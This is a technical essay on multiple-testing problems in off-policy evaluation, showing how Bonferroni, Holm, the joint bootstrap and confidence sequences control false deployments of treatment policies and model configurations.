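Machine learning researchers have tested thousands of models on the same public benchmarks for years, apparently without much damage. Mania and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers, including two of them, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy generally dropped on the new sets, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, and the researchers found little or no sign of overfitting from repeated use.

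That reassurance depends on the size of the test set. ImageNet's has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a typical model's accuracy is about 0.19 percentage points. An error of a full point would be more than five standard errors, so it almost never happens. Mania and colleagues calculate that, even ignoring the similarity between models, one could test 257,397 models before the chance of any error that large reached 5%. Accounting for the similarity they observed between pairs of models raises this number about fourfold.

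Tests of a sepsis policy don't have this margin. If all 5,800 test patients counted equally, the standard error of a 91% survival rate would be about 0.37 points. Importance weights can easily reduce the effective sample size to 400, which raises the standard error to 1.4 points. An error of one point is then common, yet a one-point gain in survival would be a good reason to deploy a policy. Similarity among the checkpoints still reduces the risk of a false deployment, but it doesn't make a small test split as reliable as a large benchmark.

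### The winner looks better than it is

Testing many checkpoints on one split can cause a false pass. It also makes the chosen checkpoint's estimate too high, even if the checkpoint really is better than the baseline.

When 30 independent checkpoints are equally good, the one with the highest estimate wins by luck, and its estimate is on average 2.04 standard errors too high. With an effective sample size of 400 and a true survival rate of 91% for every checkpoint, the winner would appear to achieve about 93.9%. Mortality would appear to fall from 9% to 6.1%, a reduction of about a third, even though the policy prevents no deaths.

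The winner's lower bound has the same problem. The winner's estimate is on average 2.04 standard errors too high, and the bound is only 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, so on average the bound is 0.40 standard errors above the policy's true value. It exceeds the true value 78.5% of the time, when it should do so at most 5% of the time. This is true whatever the baseline is. If all 30 checkpoints would achieve 91% and the doctors achieve 85%, no false deployment is possible, but the hospital will still expect too much from the new policy.

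A correlation of ρ between the checkpoints' estimates shrinks the inflation by a factor of √(1−ρ), because error that all the checkpoints share doesn't affect which one scores highest. At a correlation of 0.9, the inflation is 0.65 standard errors, or 0.9 percentage points in the survival example. The shared error may still make all the estimates too high or all too low. The inflation is also smaller when one checkpoint is truly far ahead, because luck then has less effect on which one is selected.

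Sun and colleagues measured both harms, and for a procedure that used no statistical test, false acceptances were common but the final gain was only slightly overstated. The procedure accepted the proposal with the largest gain on the reused set. With 2,000 examples, 75 of its roughly 390 accepted changes brought no improvement. Its final program was still 7.04 percentage points more accurate than the original, and the reused set overstated this gain by only 0.43 points. With 10,000 examples, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points, but there were still 71 false acceptances. This may be tolerable for a classifier that can drop a useless change a few rounds later, but a hospital that has just changed how it treats patients has more reason to care about each false acceptance.

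### Picking the best or stopping at the first pass

A team could test all 30 checkpoints and deploy the one with the highest lower bound, or it could stop and deploy the first one that passes. Stopping early usually takes fewer tests, but it doesn't make a false deployment less likely when all the checkpoints are equal to the baseline. Under both rules, a false deployment happens whenever at least one of the 30 would pass. If the tests are independent, a team that stops at the first pass has a 51% chance of stopping by its 14th test.

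The argument doesn't need the checkpoints to be equal. Let A be the event that at least one checkpoint no better than the baseline has a lower bound above it. Under any rule that deploys only checkpoints whose bounds pass, a false deployment requires A to happen. Therefore

Pr(false deployment) ≤ Pr(A),

and Pr(A) is the family-wise error rate. A method that limits this rate to 5% protects a team that picks the highest bound, one that stops at the first pass, and one that lets a doctor choose among the checkpoints that passed.

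The actual risk can be much lower than this limit, and it does depend on the team's rule for choosing a checkpoint. Suppose the first 15 checkpoints equal the baseline and the last 15 are three standard errors better, with independent tests and equal standard errors. The family-wise error rate, which is the chance that at least one of the first 15 passes, is 54%. A team that deploys the first checkpoint to pass makes a false deployment whenever this happens, because it never reaches the better checkpoints. A team that tests all 30 and deploys the one with the highest bound makes a false deployment well under 1% of the time, because one of the first 15 would have to beat all 15 better ones.

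Choosing among estimators also adds tests. Radi computed three bounds for each checkpoint, so a team that would deploy if any of them passed has 90 chances of a false pass. Because the three bounds use the same patients, the false deployment rate will be below the 99% that independent tests would give, but it can't be lower than the rate for any one estimator alone. Choosing among several training runs adds more candidates.

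Radi proposes two ways to handle the problem. One is to rely only on the guarantee for the last iteration. This works if the team names the final checkpoint in advance and will not deploy any other, but it fails if the last iteration is the one where the procedure stopped. The procedure stops early only when a bound passes, and if every checkpoint is equal in value to the baseline, every bound that passes is wrong.

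The other proposal is to compute lower bounds only once the ordinary estimate shows an improvement. This saves a lot of computing time, but it does almost nothing to prevent false passes if the estimate comes from the same test split. A lower bound is nearly always below its estimate, so a checkpoint whose bound is above the baseline would nearly always have passed the screening too.

### Selection, repeated testing and adaptive dependence

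Sun and colleagues distinguish three sources of false acceptances. Selection among candidates means choosing the best of several at one point in the process, which favours the one whose results were most inflated by chance. Repeated testing creates more opportunities for a bad candidate to pass by chance. Adaptive dependence arises when earlier results on the test data influence later candidates, which then begin to fit that sample.

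The sepsis design involves repeated testing, and also selection if the team looks at all 30 results and deploys the best checkpoint. Both would occur even with new patients for every test, and standard corrections for the number of tests can deal with them.

The checkpoints do not depend adaptively on the test results as long as training uses only the training patients. The checkpoint after 200,000 updates is the same policy whatever the bounds at 10,000 or 100,000 updates were. Stopping at the first checkpoint that passes doesn't change this, because the test results decide only whether the team reaches a later checkpoint, not what that checkpoint recommends.

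After looking at the test curves, Radi remarks that the policy may need further tuning. Suppose a team changes the learning rate because of those curves, trains again and tests 30 new checkpoints on the same patients. If the team keeps whichever settings raise the curves, it is using the test split for training, only more slowly, and even a single test of the final policy no longer has a 5% error rate. Tuning the evaluation has a similar effect. Radi lists reward scaling and the learned model's settings among the things a team should tune. A team that tunes them by looking at the resulting bounds may choose the settings that make its policy look better than it is.

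A candidate can also depend on the test data indirectly. Thomas and colleagues describe the algorithm Daedalus2, which deploys improved policies, collects new data with them and keeps all its old test trajectories for later tests. The first test determines which policy collects the next batch of training data, and that batch helps shape the next candidate. The algorithm then tests this candidate partly on the trajectories from the first test. Thomas and colleagues accept this because they expect the bias to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test set. The low error rates in their experiments are consistent with this expectation but don't prove that it holds for other problems.

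In the worst case, choosing candidates based on earlier test results increases the error much more than adding candidates to a list fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues note that for k models chosen without looking at n test examples, the largest error grows roughly in proportion to √(log k / n). For models chosen adaptively, it can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 30 to 300 candidates therefore increases the possible error by about 30% if the team fixed them in advance, but can more than triple it if earlier test results influenced which candidates came later.

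## Does fresh data for every test solve the problem?

Fresh data solve part of the problem. Suppose a hospital tests each new checkpoint on patients who arrived after it had finished training that checkpoint. Those patients can't have influenced the policy, so a valid 95% bound is wrong at most 5% of the time, even if the team designed the policy after studying every earlier test result. Fresh data therefore remove adaptive dependence. But each test is still another chance to make an error. If ten policies are all exactly as good as the doctors, the chance that at least one passes is

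1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%.

When checkpoints are similar, fresh data can even raise the chance of at least one false pass. For ten checkpoints whose estimates have a correlation of 0.9 on a shared split, that chance is about 12%. It rises to 40% if each checkpoint is tested on a separate group of patients, because the errors in their estimates are then independent.

### What Radi and colleagues avoided

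Radi and colleagues drew new samples for each evaluation "to avoid the multiple comparisons problem". They define that problem as running several tests while reusing the data, which new samples do avoid. Statisticians usually use the term more broadly, to mean that errors accumulate with the number of tests, whether or not the tests share data.

Their procedure repeatedly trains and tests the policy until a lower bound on its value exceeds the baseline, for at most ten rounds in the experiments. Even if the policy had never become better than the baseline, a team following this procedure could have had a 40.1% chance of deploying it.

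The ten tests weren't completely separate either. Radi kept improving the estimate of the behaviour policy as each round added test data. The importance weights in round five therefore depended partly on trajectories from the first four rounds, and an error in the estimate could push several bounds in the same direction.

### Why the last iteration isn't special

Radi's proposal to rely only on the last iteration's guarantee goes back to Thomas, whose dissertation points out that if an algorithm runs for k iterations, the chance that it accepts a bad policy in the last one is at most δ. As the previous section explained, this argument fails when a passed test ends the loop, even with fresh data for every test.

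If 1,000 hospitals run the loop and every policy they test is exactly as good as their doctors, about 50 get a false pass on the first test and stop. Of the other 950, about 48 stop after the second test, and so on. After ten rounds, about 401 hospitals have deployed a new policy. Each did so in its last iteration, after wrongly concluding that the policy was better than its doctors.

If the hospitals had instead agreed to run ten rounds and consider only the tenth policy, about 50 would have made a false deployment. They would have used the other nine tests only to monitor training.

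A team can add the trajectories from each finished test to its training data, because the next test will use new ones. This addresses Radi's objection that discarding trajectories after each test is inefficient.

### One candidate and one test

Thomas and colleagues designed their batch method to need only one test. In his dissertation, Thomas first considers a simpler plan, which is to search all the data for the policy with the highest lower bound and deploy it if that bound beats the baseline. This plan produced far too many errors in preliminary experiments. Thomas compares it to a scientist using a data set to form a hypothesis and then testing it on the same data.

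Thomas also considered correcting for the number of tests, but this makes each test less efficient. Medical researchers have to accept the lower efficiency when they want to know which of several symptoms a drug relieves. A team improving a policy needs only one good policy, so it can choose a candidate first and test only that one.

The batch method uses a fifth of the trajectories for training. From these, it predicts the lower bound that each policy it considers would get on the much larger test split. If the predicted bound is below the baseline, that bound is the policy's score. Otherwise, the score is the policy's estimated value. The search therefore looks for the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass.

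This prediction depends on the size of the test split. In the sepsis example from the first section, suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients and puts 200 in the training split and 800 in the test split. If the team computed the lower bound from the 200 training patients, a policy with an estimated survival rate of 0.80 would have a bound of about 0.65, which is below the doctors' 0.69. With 800 test patients, the predicted bound is about 0.72, so the policy is worth testing. If its true value is 0.80, it has about a 76% chance of passing.

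The 5% limit holds however the team chose the candidate, as long as the choice didn't depend on the test split. The team could compare a thousand policies on the training data or ask a doctor to pick one. With the 30 sepsis checkpoints, it could set aside some training patients to compare them, choose one, and test that one on all 5,800 test patients. But the team gets only one attempt. If it picks a mediocre checkpoint that fails the test, it can't try a better one on the same patients without giving up the guarantee.

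### Repeating the test with Daedalus

Thomas and colleagues also wanted an algorithm that keeps improving a policy as data arrive. They called it Daedalus. It maintains a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial policy, and each round works as follows:

1. The policy on the list with the highest estimated value collects a batch of new trajectories.
2. A fifth of the batch goes into the training data and the rest into the test data.
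3. The batch method chooses a candidate from all the training data and tests it once on the test data.
4. If the candidate passes and its estimated value is higher than that of every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test data. Otherwise it keeps the test data for the next round.

Test data can be kept after a failure because a failed test doesn't change which policy collects the next batch, and the next candidate depends only on training data. The old test trajectories therefore haven't influenced the candidate they will help to test. After a success, the new policy may collect the next batch, so the old test trajectories have helped determine what the next candidate learns from. Emptying the test data after a success keeps those trajectories from being used to test that candidate.

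Using fresh data for every test keeps the error rate of each test at or below δ, but errors still accumulate over the rounds. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the limit on the chance of adding at least one bad policy in k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ, or 1 if kδ is larger, and credited Dohyun P. Kim with finding the mistake. For ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the correction raises the limit from 10% to 50%. The dissertation already had the right formula.

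Thomas left open whether the slightly lower limit 1 − (1−δ)ᵏ also holds, because the candidates share training data. This wouldn't matter if every test used only new trajectories. Each test would have at least a 95% chance of avoiding an error, whatever had happened before, so the chance of avoiding errors in all k tests would be at least 0.95ᵏ. The bigger obstacle to proving the lower limit is that Daedalus keeps its test data after a failure. Two policies could do well on opposite kinds of patient, so a split that made the first fail would tend to make the second look better than it is. Their false passes would then rarely coincide, and the combined error rate for two tests could be nearly 10% instead of 9.75%. The difference is small, and under either limit ten tests allow a much higher error rate than one.

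Thomas and colleagues argue that multiple comparisons aren't a problem for Daedalus because its guarantee applies to each iteration. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A company that tests a new advertising policy every week could make up to 2.6 false deployments a year on average, and it might accept this if it can quickly replace a bad policy. A hospital has much more reason to limit the chance of even one false deployment across all its tests.

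The choice of baseline also matters. Thomas and colleagues kept the baseline in their experiments at the estimated value of the initial policy, even after Daedalus had found better ones. Suppose a hospital starts at a survival rate of 0.69 and moves to a policy that achieves 0.80. A later candidate with a true value of 0.75 could pass the test against 0.69, and a lucky estimate could make it look better than the current policy. If the hospital switched to it, survival would fall by five percentage points without violating the guarantee. To prevent this, the team has to raise the baseline after each deployment, an option Thomas and colleagues mention.

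### Keeping all the test data

Emptying the test data after every success leaves little data for the next test. On Mountain Car, each round collected 50 trajectories, and a test right after a success would have only 40 of them. Daedalus2, which Thomas and colleagues recommend in practice, never empties its test data. As explained in the previous section, old test trajectories can then influence a later candidate and also help test it.

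Thomas and colleagues argue that this influence is very limited, because each test produces only a yes or a no. Daedalus2 also uses test data to estimate which policy on the list is best, which they call an additional minor dependence. They expect the conservativeness of their exact inequality to far outweigh the resulting bias. They also note that Daedalus2 with that inequality is still safe until the first policy change, because until then the initial policy has collected all the data.

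The appeal to caution works for the exact inequality, which made no errors in the simulation. It is much weaker for the BCa bootstrap, whose error rate was already about 5%, leaving little room for extra bias. But BCa needs the least data, so it is the version a team would most want to use.

Daedalus2 made no errors in the gridworld or digital marketing experiments, and its error rates were below 0.6% in the longer Mountain Car experiment. But these rates don't show how often a whole series of tests includes an error. The Mountain Car curves average 100 runs of up to 900 trajectories, which means 18 tests per run. With 100 runs, the share containing an error would be a whole percentage, so the 0.6% probably refers to individual tests. Just under 0.6% of 1,800 tests is about ten errors, so up to one run in ten could have included an error.

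The digital marketing results are averages over only ten runs. Even if a quarter of all runs contained an error, ten runs would have about a 6% chance of showing none. The tasks were also easier than testing a series of policies close to the baseline, because the initial policies left plenty of room for improvement.

### Spending the error budget

When data keep arriving, a team can limit the total error rate by treating 5% as a budget for the whole series of tests and giving each test a share. If it knows that there will be ten tests, it can run each at 0.5%. If it doesn't know how many there will be, it can run test i at level

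δᵢ = δ / (i(i+1)).

Because 1/(i(i+1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), the shares add up to δ(1 − 1/(k+1)) after k tests. This sum is always less than δ, so the chance of any false pass stays below 5% however many tests the team runs. As long as every test uses fresh data, the team can use all earlier results to design each policy.

The table shows how this affects the sepsis example with ordinary importance sampling. A single test at the full 5% subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate and needs 390 patients for a 50% chance of passing.

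| Test | Error allowed | Standard errors subtracted | New patients for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.96 | 550 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 2.39 | 820 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 2.94 | 1,240 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 3.32 | 1,580 |
| 30 | 0.0054% | 3.87 | 2,150 |

These figures assume that the estimates are roughly normal even far out in the tail, which is optimistic for heavily skewed returns. Such small error rates are also awkward to use with the bootstrap. On the tenth test, δᵢ × B is only 0.9 with the usual 2,000 resamples, which rounds down to entry 0 in the sorted list, and no such entry exists. The team would need 220,000 resamples for 100 of them to fall below the bound. The bound might still be unreliable, because more resamples don't add patients.

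The shares don't have to follow this formula. A team that expects its early policies to be poor can save most of the error budget for later ones, as long as it sets each test's share before seeing that test's data. It can also screen policies on the training data and test only those that look promising. Screening uses none of the error budget, whereas a failed test's share can't be reused.

### Bounds that are valid at every sample size

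Error accumulates even if a team tests only one policy but keeps checking it as patients arrive. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size the team chose in advance. Suppose a policy is exactly as good as the baseline, and the team recomputes its 95% lower bound after each of ten equal batches, using all the data so far. The policy has about a 17% chance of passing at least one of these checks, and it would eventually pass if the team never stopped checking.

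A confidence sequence solves this problem. Its lower bounds L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, one for each sample size t, satisfy

Pr(Lₜ ≤ v(π) for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The team can check after every patient and stop whenever it likes, because the 5% covers all the checks together. The betting method from the section on single bounds can produce such a sequence, because its limit on the gambler's chance of success holds however long the betting continues.

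*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* uses a formula that gives the bound directly. In its simplest version, and leaving out smaller terms that matter less as data accumulate, the bound is

Lₜ ≈ X̄ₜ − √(2.13 × ℓₜ × Vₜ) / t, where ℓₜ = 2 ln(ln Vₜ + 1) + ln(1.65/δ).

X̄ₜ is the average of the first t weighted returns. Vₜ, which measures their spread, is the sum of the squared differences between each return and the average of the ones before it. Vₜ grows roughly in proportion to t, so the amount subtracted shrinks almost as fast as for an ordinary bound. Unlimited checking requires the double logarithm in ℓₜ, which grows extremely slowly. At δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts about 3.8 standard errors when Vₜ is 100 and about 4.2 when Vₜ is 10,000.

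If each sepsis patient's stay counts as one observation, the team would need at least 2,400 patients before a typical bound exceeded the doctors' 0.69. The bootstrap needs 390, but it is approximate and valid for only one look at the data. The exact empirical Bernstein bound needs 1,730 for one look, so the exact guarantee accounts for much of the increase.

In experiments, the bounds in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* were not much wider than approximate intervals for a single sample size. The paper's theory doesn't establish how wide they will be in general.

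Stopping early can save data. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* simulated a study to find the best of ten policies. The planned sample size gave a 90% chance of success if the best policy led the runner-up by a certain amount. When the true lead was 25% larger than assumed, the confidence sequences allowed the study to stop with about 20% less data on average. When the lead was two to three times as large as assumed, the saving was about 60–80%.

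In the same paper, the method was applied to an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, which compared eight ways to reduce the sharing of misinformation. Two of them could be ruled out after about 1,000 users. Three still had not been ruled out at the end, so checking continually doesn't guarantee an early answer.

Like other bounds, these assume that policy values stay the same over time and that the data cover every action the new policy might take. The team must also fix the list of policies in advance. Radi describes monitoring a confidence interval on a policy that keeps changing. A single confidence sequence doesn't cover a changing policy, so each new checkpoint needs its own sequence and its own share of the error budget. If earlier patients influenced the checkpoint, its sequence must also start with new patients.

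Confidence sequences are therefore most useful when a team has chosen a candidate and can wait for more patients. If the bound is just below the baseline after 2,000 patients, the team can add another 500 and check again. With an ordinary test, it would have to record a failure and start over with new patients and a smaller error rate.

### Dividing a fixed test split

Radi's sepsis study had no new patients, so a team would have to divide the existing test split into 30 parts to give each of 30 checkpoints its own test data. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of patients, so the gap between each estimate and its lower bound would be about 5.5 (√30) times as wide.

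Suppose again that importance weighting reduces the 5,800 test patients to an effective sample size of 400. At a survival rate of 91%, the lower bound is about 2.4 percentage points below the estimate. Splitting the patients into 30 parts gives each part an effective sample size of about 13, and the gap grows to about 13 points. Since only 9% of the patients died, even a policy that prevented most of the deaths would be unlikely to pass.

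Dividing the split doesn't control the total error rate either. For 30 policies exactly as good as the doctors, it is still 78.5%. To bring it below 5%, the team would also have to run each test at 0.17%, which would make the gap about 9.8 times as wide as for a single test on the whole split.

If the checkpoints didn't depend on earlier test results, testing all 30 on the whole split is better than dividing it. Testing each at 0.17% gives the same 5% limit, and the gap is only about 1.8 times as wide as for a single test. Separate test data are worth the wider gap mainly when earlier results have shaped later policies, and even then a team should divide the split into as few parts as possible. With three parts, the gap is about 1.7 times as wide before any correction for the number of tests.

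## How can one test split serve a fixed list of checkpoints?

A team can keep the test split whole, instead of dividing it, and make each test stricter. This works if the team fixed its list of checkpoints without looking at the test patients. A list like Radi's 30 sepsis checkpoints qualifies if the team also chose every training setting beforehand.

The list must include every checkpoint the team might deploy, even if the team plans to stop testing at the first one that passes. With 30 checkpoints per training run, accepting a pass from any of three estimators makes 90 tests for one run, and ten runs with one estimator make 300.

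### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest correction runs each of K tests at level δ/K instead of δ. With 30 checkpoints and δ = 0.05, each bound may then be wrong only 0.167% of the time. If K₀ of the checkpoints are no better than the baseline, the union bound gives

Pr(at least one false pass) ≤ K₀ × δ/K ≤ δ.

Without the correction, the same argument gave a useless limit of 150%. The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the limit holds whether the checkpoints are nearly identical or have nothing in common. Dror and colleagues recommend Bonferroni's method for language datasets because it is usually hard to tell how such datasets depend on each other.

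Correcting for the number of checkpoints widens the gap between each estimate and its lower bound. If the estimates are roughly normal, the bound is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate for a single test and 2.94 below it for each of 30 tests, a gap 1.8 times as wide. Shrinking the gap to its single-test size takes 1.8², or about 3.2, times as much data. In the two-decision sepsis example, a 50% chance of passing requires 1,240 patients instead of 390. An 80% chance requires about 2,060 instead of 890, which is only 2.3 times as many.

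The table shows how the amount of data needed grows with the number of tests. The last two columns give the total data needed to keep the gap as narrow as in a single test, as a multiple of the data used for that single test. Both plans limit the total error rate to 5%.

| Tests | Error allowed in each | Standard errors subtracted | Data if all share one split | Data if the split is divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
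| 1 | 5% | 1.645 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 30 | 0.17% | 2.94 | 3.2 | 96 |
| 90 | 0.056% | 3.26 | 3.9 | 350 |
| 300 | 0.017% | 3.59 | 4.8 | 1,400 |

Going from 30 tests to 300 widens the gap by only 22%, so a team has little reason to leave candidates off the list to reduce the correction. Dividing the split would widen the gap far more.

If the 30 tests are independent and every checkpoint equals the baseline, the Bonferroni correction gives a total error rate of 4.9%, just under the 5% limit. But if the checkpoints' estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the rate is only about 0.9%, and the team's bounds are much lower than a 5% limit requires.

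### What the correction does to a bootstrapped bound

Running the bootstrap at level 0.05/30 causes two problems, and more resamples solve only one of them. With the usual 2,000 resamples, the percentile rule uses the third-lowest estimate (⌊2,000 × 0.05/30⌋ = 3), which varies a lot from one run of the bootstrap to the next. If the resampled estimates are roughly normal, it usually lies 2.7 to 3.3 standard errors below the original estimate, so whether a checkpoint passes can depend on chance alone.

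With the 224 resamples that Radi used for WDR, the formula gives entry 0, which doesn't exist. Using the lowest of the 224 instead would test each checkpoint at a level of about 0.44%, and 30 such tests could have a total error rate of 13%. The team needs 60,000 resamples per checkpoint for 100 of them to fall below the bound. With FQE, that would require refitting the estimator 1.8 million times for the 30 checkpoints.

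The other problem is that a bootstrap can be accurate at an error rate of 5% and badly wrong at 0.17%. Take the earlier policy that fails in 1% of episodes, now with 300 test episodes instead of 50. The bound is wrong whenever the split contains no failures, which happens 4.9% of the time. That is just within the 5% allowed at δ = 0.05, but 29 times the 0.17% allowed at δ = 0.05/30. With thirty such checkpoints that fail independently of each other, there would be a 78% chance that at least one bound is too high, despite the correction.

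The exact binomial bound doesn't have this problem. After 300 successes in a row, it is 99.0% for a single test and 97.9% for one of 30. The correction also raises the data requirements of exact methods by a smaller factor. Those requirements grow roughly in proportion to ln(1/δ), or ln(2/δ) for empirical Bernstein, so dividing δ by 30 only about doubles them. The table extends the earlier comparison of methods on the sepsis example, again for a 50% chance of passing with ordinary importance sampling.

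| Method | Patients for one test | Patients for one of 30 tests |
|---|---|---|
| t-test or bootstrap | 390 | 1,240 |
| Betting, with the best fixed stake | 740 | 1,580 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1,730 | 3,320 |
| Hoeffding | 2,850 | 6,090 |

Betting needs about 90% more patients than the bootstrap for a single test but only about 27% more for one of 30 tests, though, as before, the figures for both methods are somewhat optimistic. A team that plans to use Bonferroni with many checkpoints should therefore consider an exact bound, even if it would use the bootstrap for a single policy.

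### Resampling all the checkpoints together

Bonferroni is too strict for similar checkpoints because it ignores the correlation between their estimates. The joint bootstrap measures that correlation by using the same resampled patients for every checkpoint:

1. For each checkpoint k, compute the estimate v̂ₖ and its standard error sₖ from the test split.
2. Draw n trajectories with replacement, and use this one resample for all 30 checkpoints.
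3. For each checkpoint, compute the new estimate v̂ₖ* and its standard error sₖ*, and from them the standardised error (v̂ₖ* − v̂ₖ)/sₖ*.
4. Record the largest of the 30 standardised errors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are B of these maxima, and let q be their 95th percentile.
6. Use Lₖ = v̂ₖ − q × sₖ as the lower bound for every checkpoint.

At least one of the 30 bounds is too high exactly when the largest of the real standardised errors, (v̂ₖ − v(πₖ))/sₖ, is greater than q. The resamples approximate how that largest error varies, so with enough data at least one bound is too high about 5% of the time. If the checkpoints are nearly identical, their errors rise and fall together and the largest is not much bigger than the others, so q is close to 1.645, the multiplier for a single test. If the checkpoints have little in common, q is close to the Bonferroni multiplier, 2.94.

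For normal errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair, q is the solution of

∫ φ(c) × Φ((q − √ρ × c) / √(1−ρ))³⁰ dc = 0.95.

At a correlation of 0.9, the multiplier q is 2.23. The gap is then 1.35 times as wide as for a single test, so offsetting the extra width takes 1.8 times as much data instead of 3.2 times. In the sepsis example, about 710 patients then give a 50% chance of passing. q is 1.84 at a correlation of 0.99, 2.75 at 0.5 and 2.93 for independent estimates. The team doesn't need to know the correlation or assume it is the same for every pair, because the resamples reproduce the correlations in the test patients' data.

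The joint bootstrap also needs fewer resamples than Bonferroni. It uses the 95th percentile of the maxima, so with B = 2,000 there are 100 values beyond q.

A team that doesn't know the baseline can apply the same steps to the differences between each checkpoint and the doctors. In an earlier example, the estimates had a correlation of 0.9 and the differences had a correlation of only 0.5, so using differences raises the multiplier from 2.23 to 2.75. But if the doctors' estimate contains only luck that it shares with the checkpoints, the standard errors of the differences are less than half those of the estimates, so the gap still shrinks by about 45%.

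Dividing by each resample's own standard error, sₖ*, matters when a policy usually does well but occasionally ends in disaster. A resample with too few disasters has a high estimate and a small standard error, so its standardised error is large and q rises. Dividing by the original sₖ would repeat the mistake of the reversed percentile method. But FQE and learned models usually have no simple formula for sₖ*, and a second bootstrap inside each resample would be very slow.

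Economists developed this approach for the same problem. White's *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000) defines data snooping as using a dataset more than once for inference or model selection, and calls it endemic. It is hard to avoid with economic time series because there is usually only one history to analyse, much as a hospital has only one archive. White's test checks whether the best of many forecasting models really beats a benchmark. The *AFE Week 4 handout*, a set of course slides on the method, arranges the data in a matrix with a row for each period and a column for each model. For treatment policies, the rows are patients and the columns are checkpoints.

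The joint bootstrap is only approximate, so it is what Thomas and colleagues call semi-safe. It requires independent patients and a split large enough for the resamples to reproduce how all 30 estimates vary together. One checkpoint whose estimate depends on a few huge weights can make q unreliable for the whole list. The joint bootstrap also doesn't help with unseen failures, because a checkpoint with no failures in the split has a standard error of 0, so a larger q doesn't lower its bound.

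*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a related method by Westfall and Young that shuffles the data instead of resampling them. The method requires a way of shuffling that would leave the data's distribution unchanged if every candidate were as bad as the null hypothesis allows. Shuffling the labels of a classification dataset can have this property, but there is no obvious equivalent for patients' records.

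### Holm's step-down rule

Bonferroni uses the same strict error level for every checkpoint. Holm's rule, published in 1979, uses p-values and relaxes the level each time a checkpoint passes. Here, a checkpoint's p-value is the smallest error level at which its lower bound exceeds the baseline, so a small p-value is strong evidence that the checkpoint is better. Farzaneh and Simeone prove that these p-values are valid if the bound is valid at every level.

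The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with δ/K, the next with δ/(K−1), and so on, and stops at the first checkpoint that fails. With 30 checkpoints, the level starts at 0.167% and rises to 0.25% once ten have passed, which lowers the multiplier from 2.94 to 2.81.

This rule keeps the total error rate to at most 5%. Suppose K₀ checkpoints are no better than the baseline, and consider the first of them to pass. Only the K − K₀ better checkpoints can have passed before it, so at least K₀ checkpoints are left and the level is at most δ/K₀. A false pass therefore requires at least one of the K₀ bad checkpoints to have a p-value of δ/K₀ or less. By the union bound, this happens with probability at most K₀ × δ/K₀ = δ. Like Bonferroni, the rule works for any correlation between the checkpoints' p-values.

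Every checkpoint that passes under Bonferroni also passes under Holm. But if nothing passes under Bonferroni, nothing passes under Holm either, because both rules compare the smallest p-value with δ/K. For a team that needs only one policy, Holm can still help by giving it more passing checkpoints to choose from. For example, a doctor might prefer the twelfth-best checkpoint because it prescribes fewer drugs.

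The joint bootstrap also has a step-down version, in which the team recomputes q after some checkpoints pass, using only the remaining ones, and tests those again. At a correlation of 0.9, removing ten of 30 checkpoints lowers q only from 2.23 to 2.18. Hochberg's rule uses the same levels as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value, which can let more checkpoints pass. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence.

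### Holm's rule in StepCOPS

StepCOPS, a method Shihab and colleagues proposed in September 2026, shows how much a wider choice can matter. They wanted to select one of 24 language-model configurations, all fixed in advance, which combined six models with two sets of standing instructions and two settings for how randomly the model picks words. Each answer's score was the median of three other language models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, minus a penalty for disagreement.

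They were interested in each configuration's bad answers, so they bounded the lower 10% quantile of its scores, the score that 90% of its answers should reach. The method has two stages:

1. On a proposal split of 4,000 prompts, it finds the score below which 7.5% of each configuration's answers fall. This is the configuration's proposed floor.
2. On a certification split of 2,500 new prompts, it counts how many answers score below the proposed floor. An exact binomial test, with Holm's rule for all 24, then determines which floors to certify.

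The method selects the configuration with the highest certified floor, or none if that floor is below a minimum set in advance. Because the floors come from separate prompts, the team can propose them however it likes without affecting the error rate. Proposing the 7.5% point for a 10% quantile leaves some room for error. If exactly 10% of answers were below the floor, the team would expect to see 250 such answers out of 2,500.

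In one worked example with 24 tests, the configuration with the highest proposed floor, 62.4, had 209 answers below it and a p-value of 0.0029, the tenth smallest. It would have failed at Bonferroni's level of 0.05/24 = 0.0021. Under Holm's rule, the level had risen to 0.05/15 = 0.0033 because nine other configurations had already passed, so this one passed too and the method selected it.

In 500 repetitions, Holm selected a configuration with a valid floor 96.4% of the time and selected nothing in 2.4% of trials. With the same proposed floors, Bonferroni's selected floor was valid 97.0% of the time, and it selected nothing in 5.6% of trials. Holm certified 10.8 configurations on average, compared with 7.4 for Bonferroni, and its highest certified floor was 1.5 points higher. Holm can select a configuration here when Bonferroni selects none, because the configurations that pass under Bonferroni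 may all have floors below the minimum, and an additional one that passes under Holm may have a high enough floor.

A bootstrapped lower bound on the same quantile held for the selected configuration in only 91.0% of trials. This is further evidence against relying on a bootstrap in the tail, although a low quantile is harder to bootstrap than an average.

StepCOPS doesn't bound a policy's value. The configuration with the highest average score had an average of 82.4 and a lower 10% quantile of 49.6, while the one StepCOPS usually selected had an average of 78.6 and a quantile of 65.1. A team that cares about average survival would need a different test. The guarantee also covers only the judges' scores, which may not match what people consider a good or safe answer.

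Shihab and colleagues found a similar gap when they scored policies for simulated robots with a doubly robust estimate that capped large weights. In about 24% of 140 cases, the 10th percentile of the scores was higher than the 10th percentile of the policy's actual returns. A valid lower bound for the scores could then be too high for the returns, and correcting for multiple testing would not reveal this.

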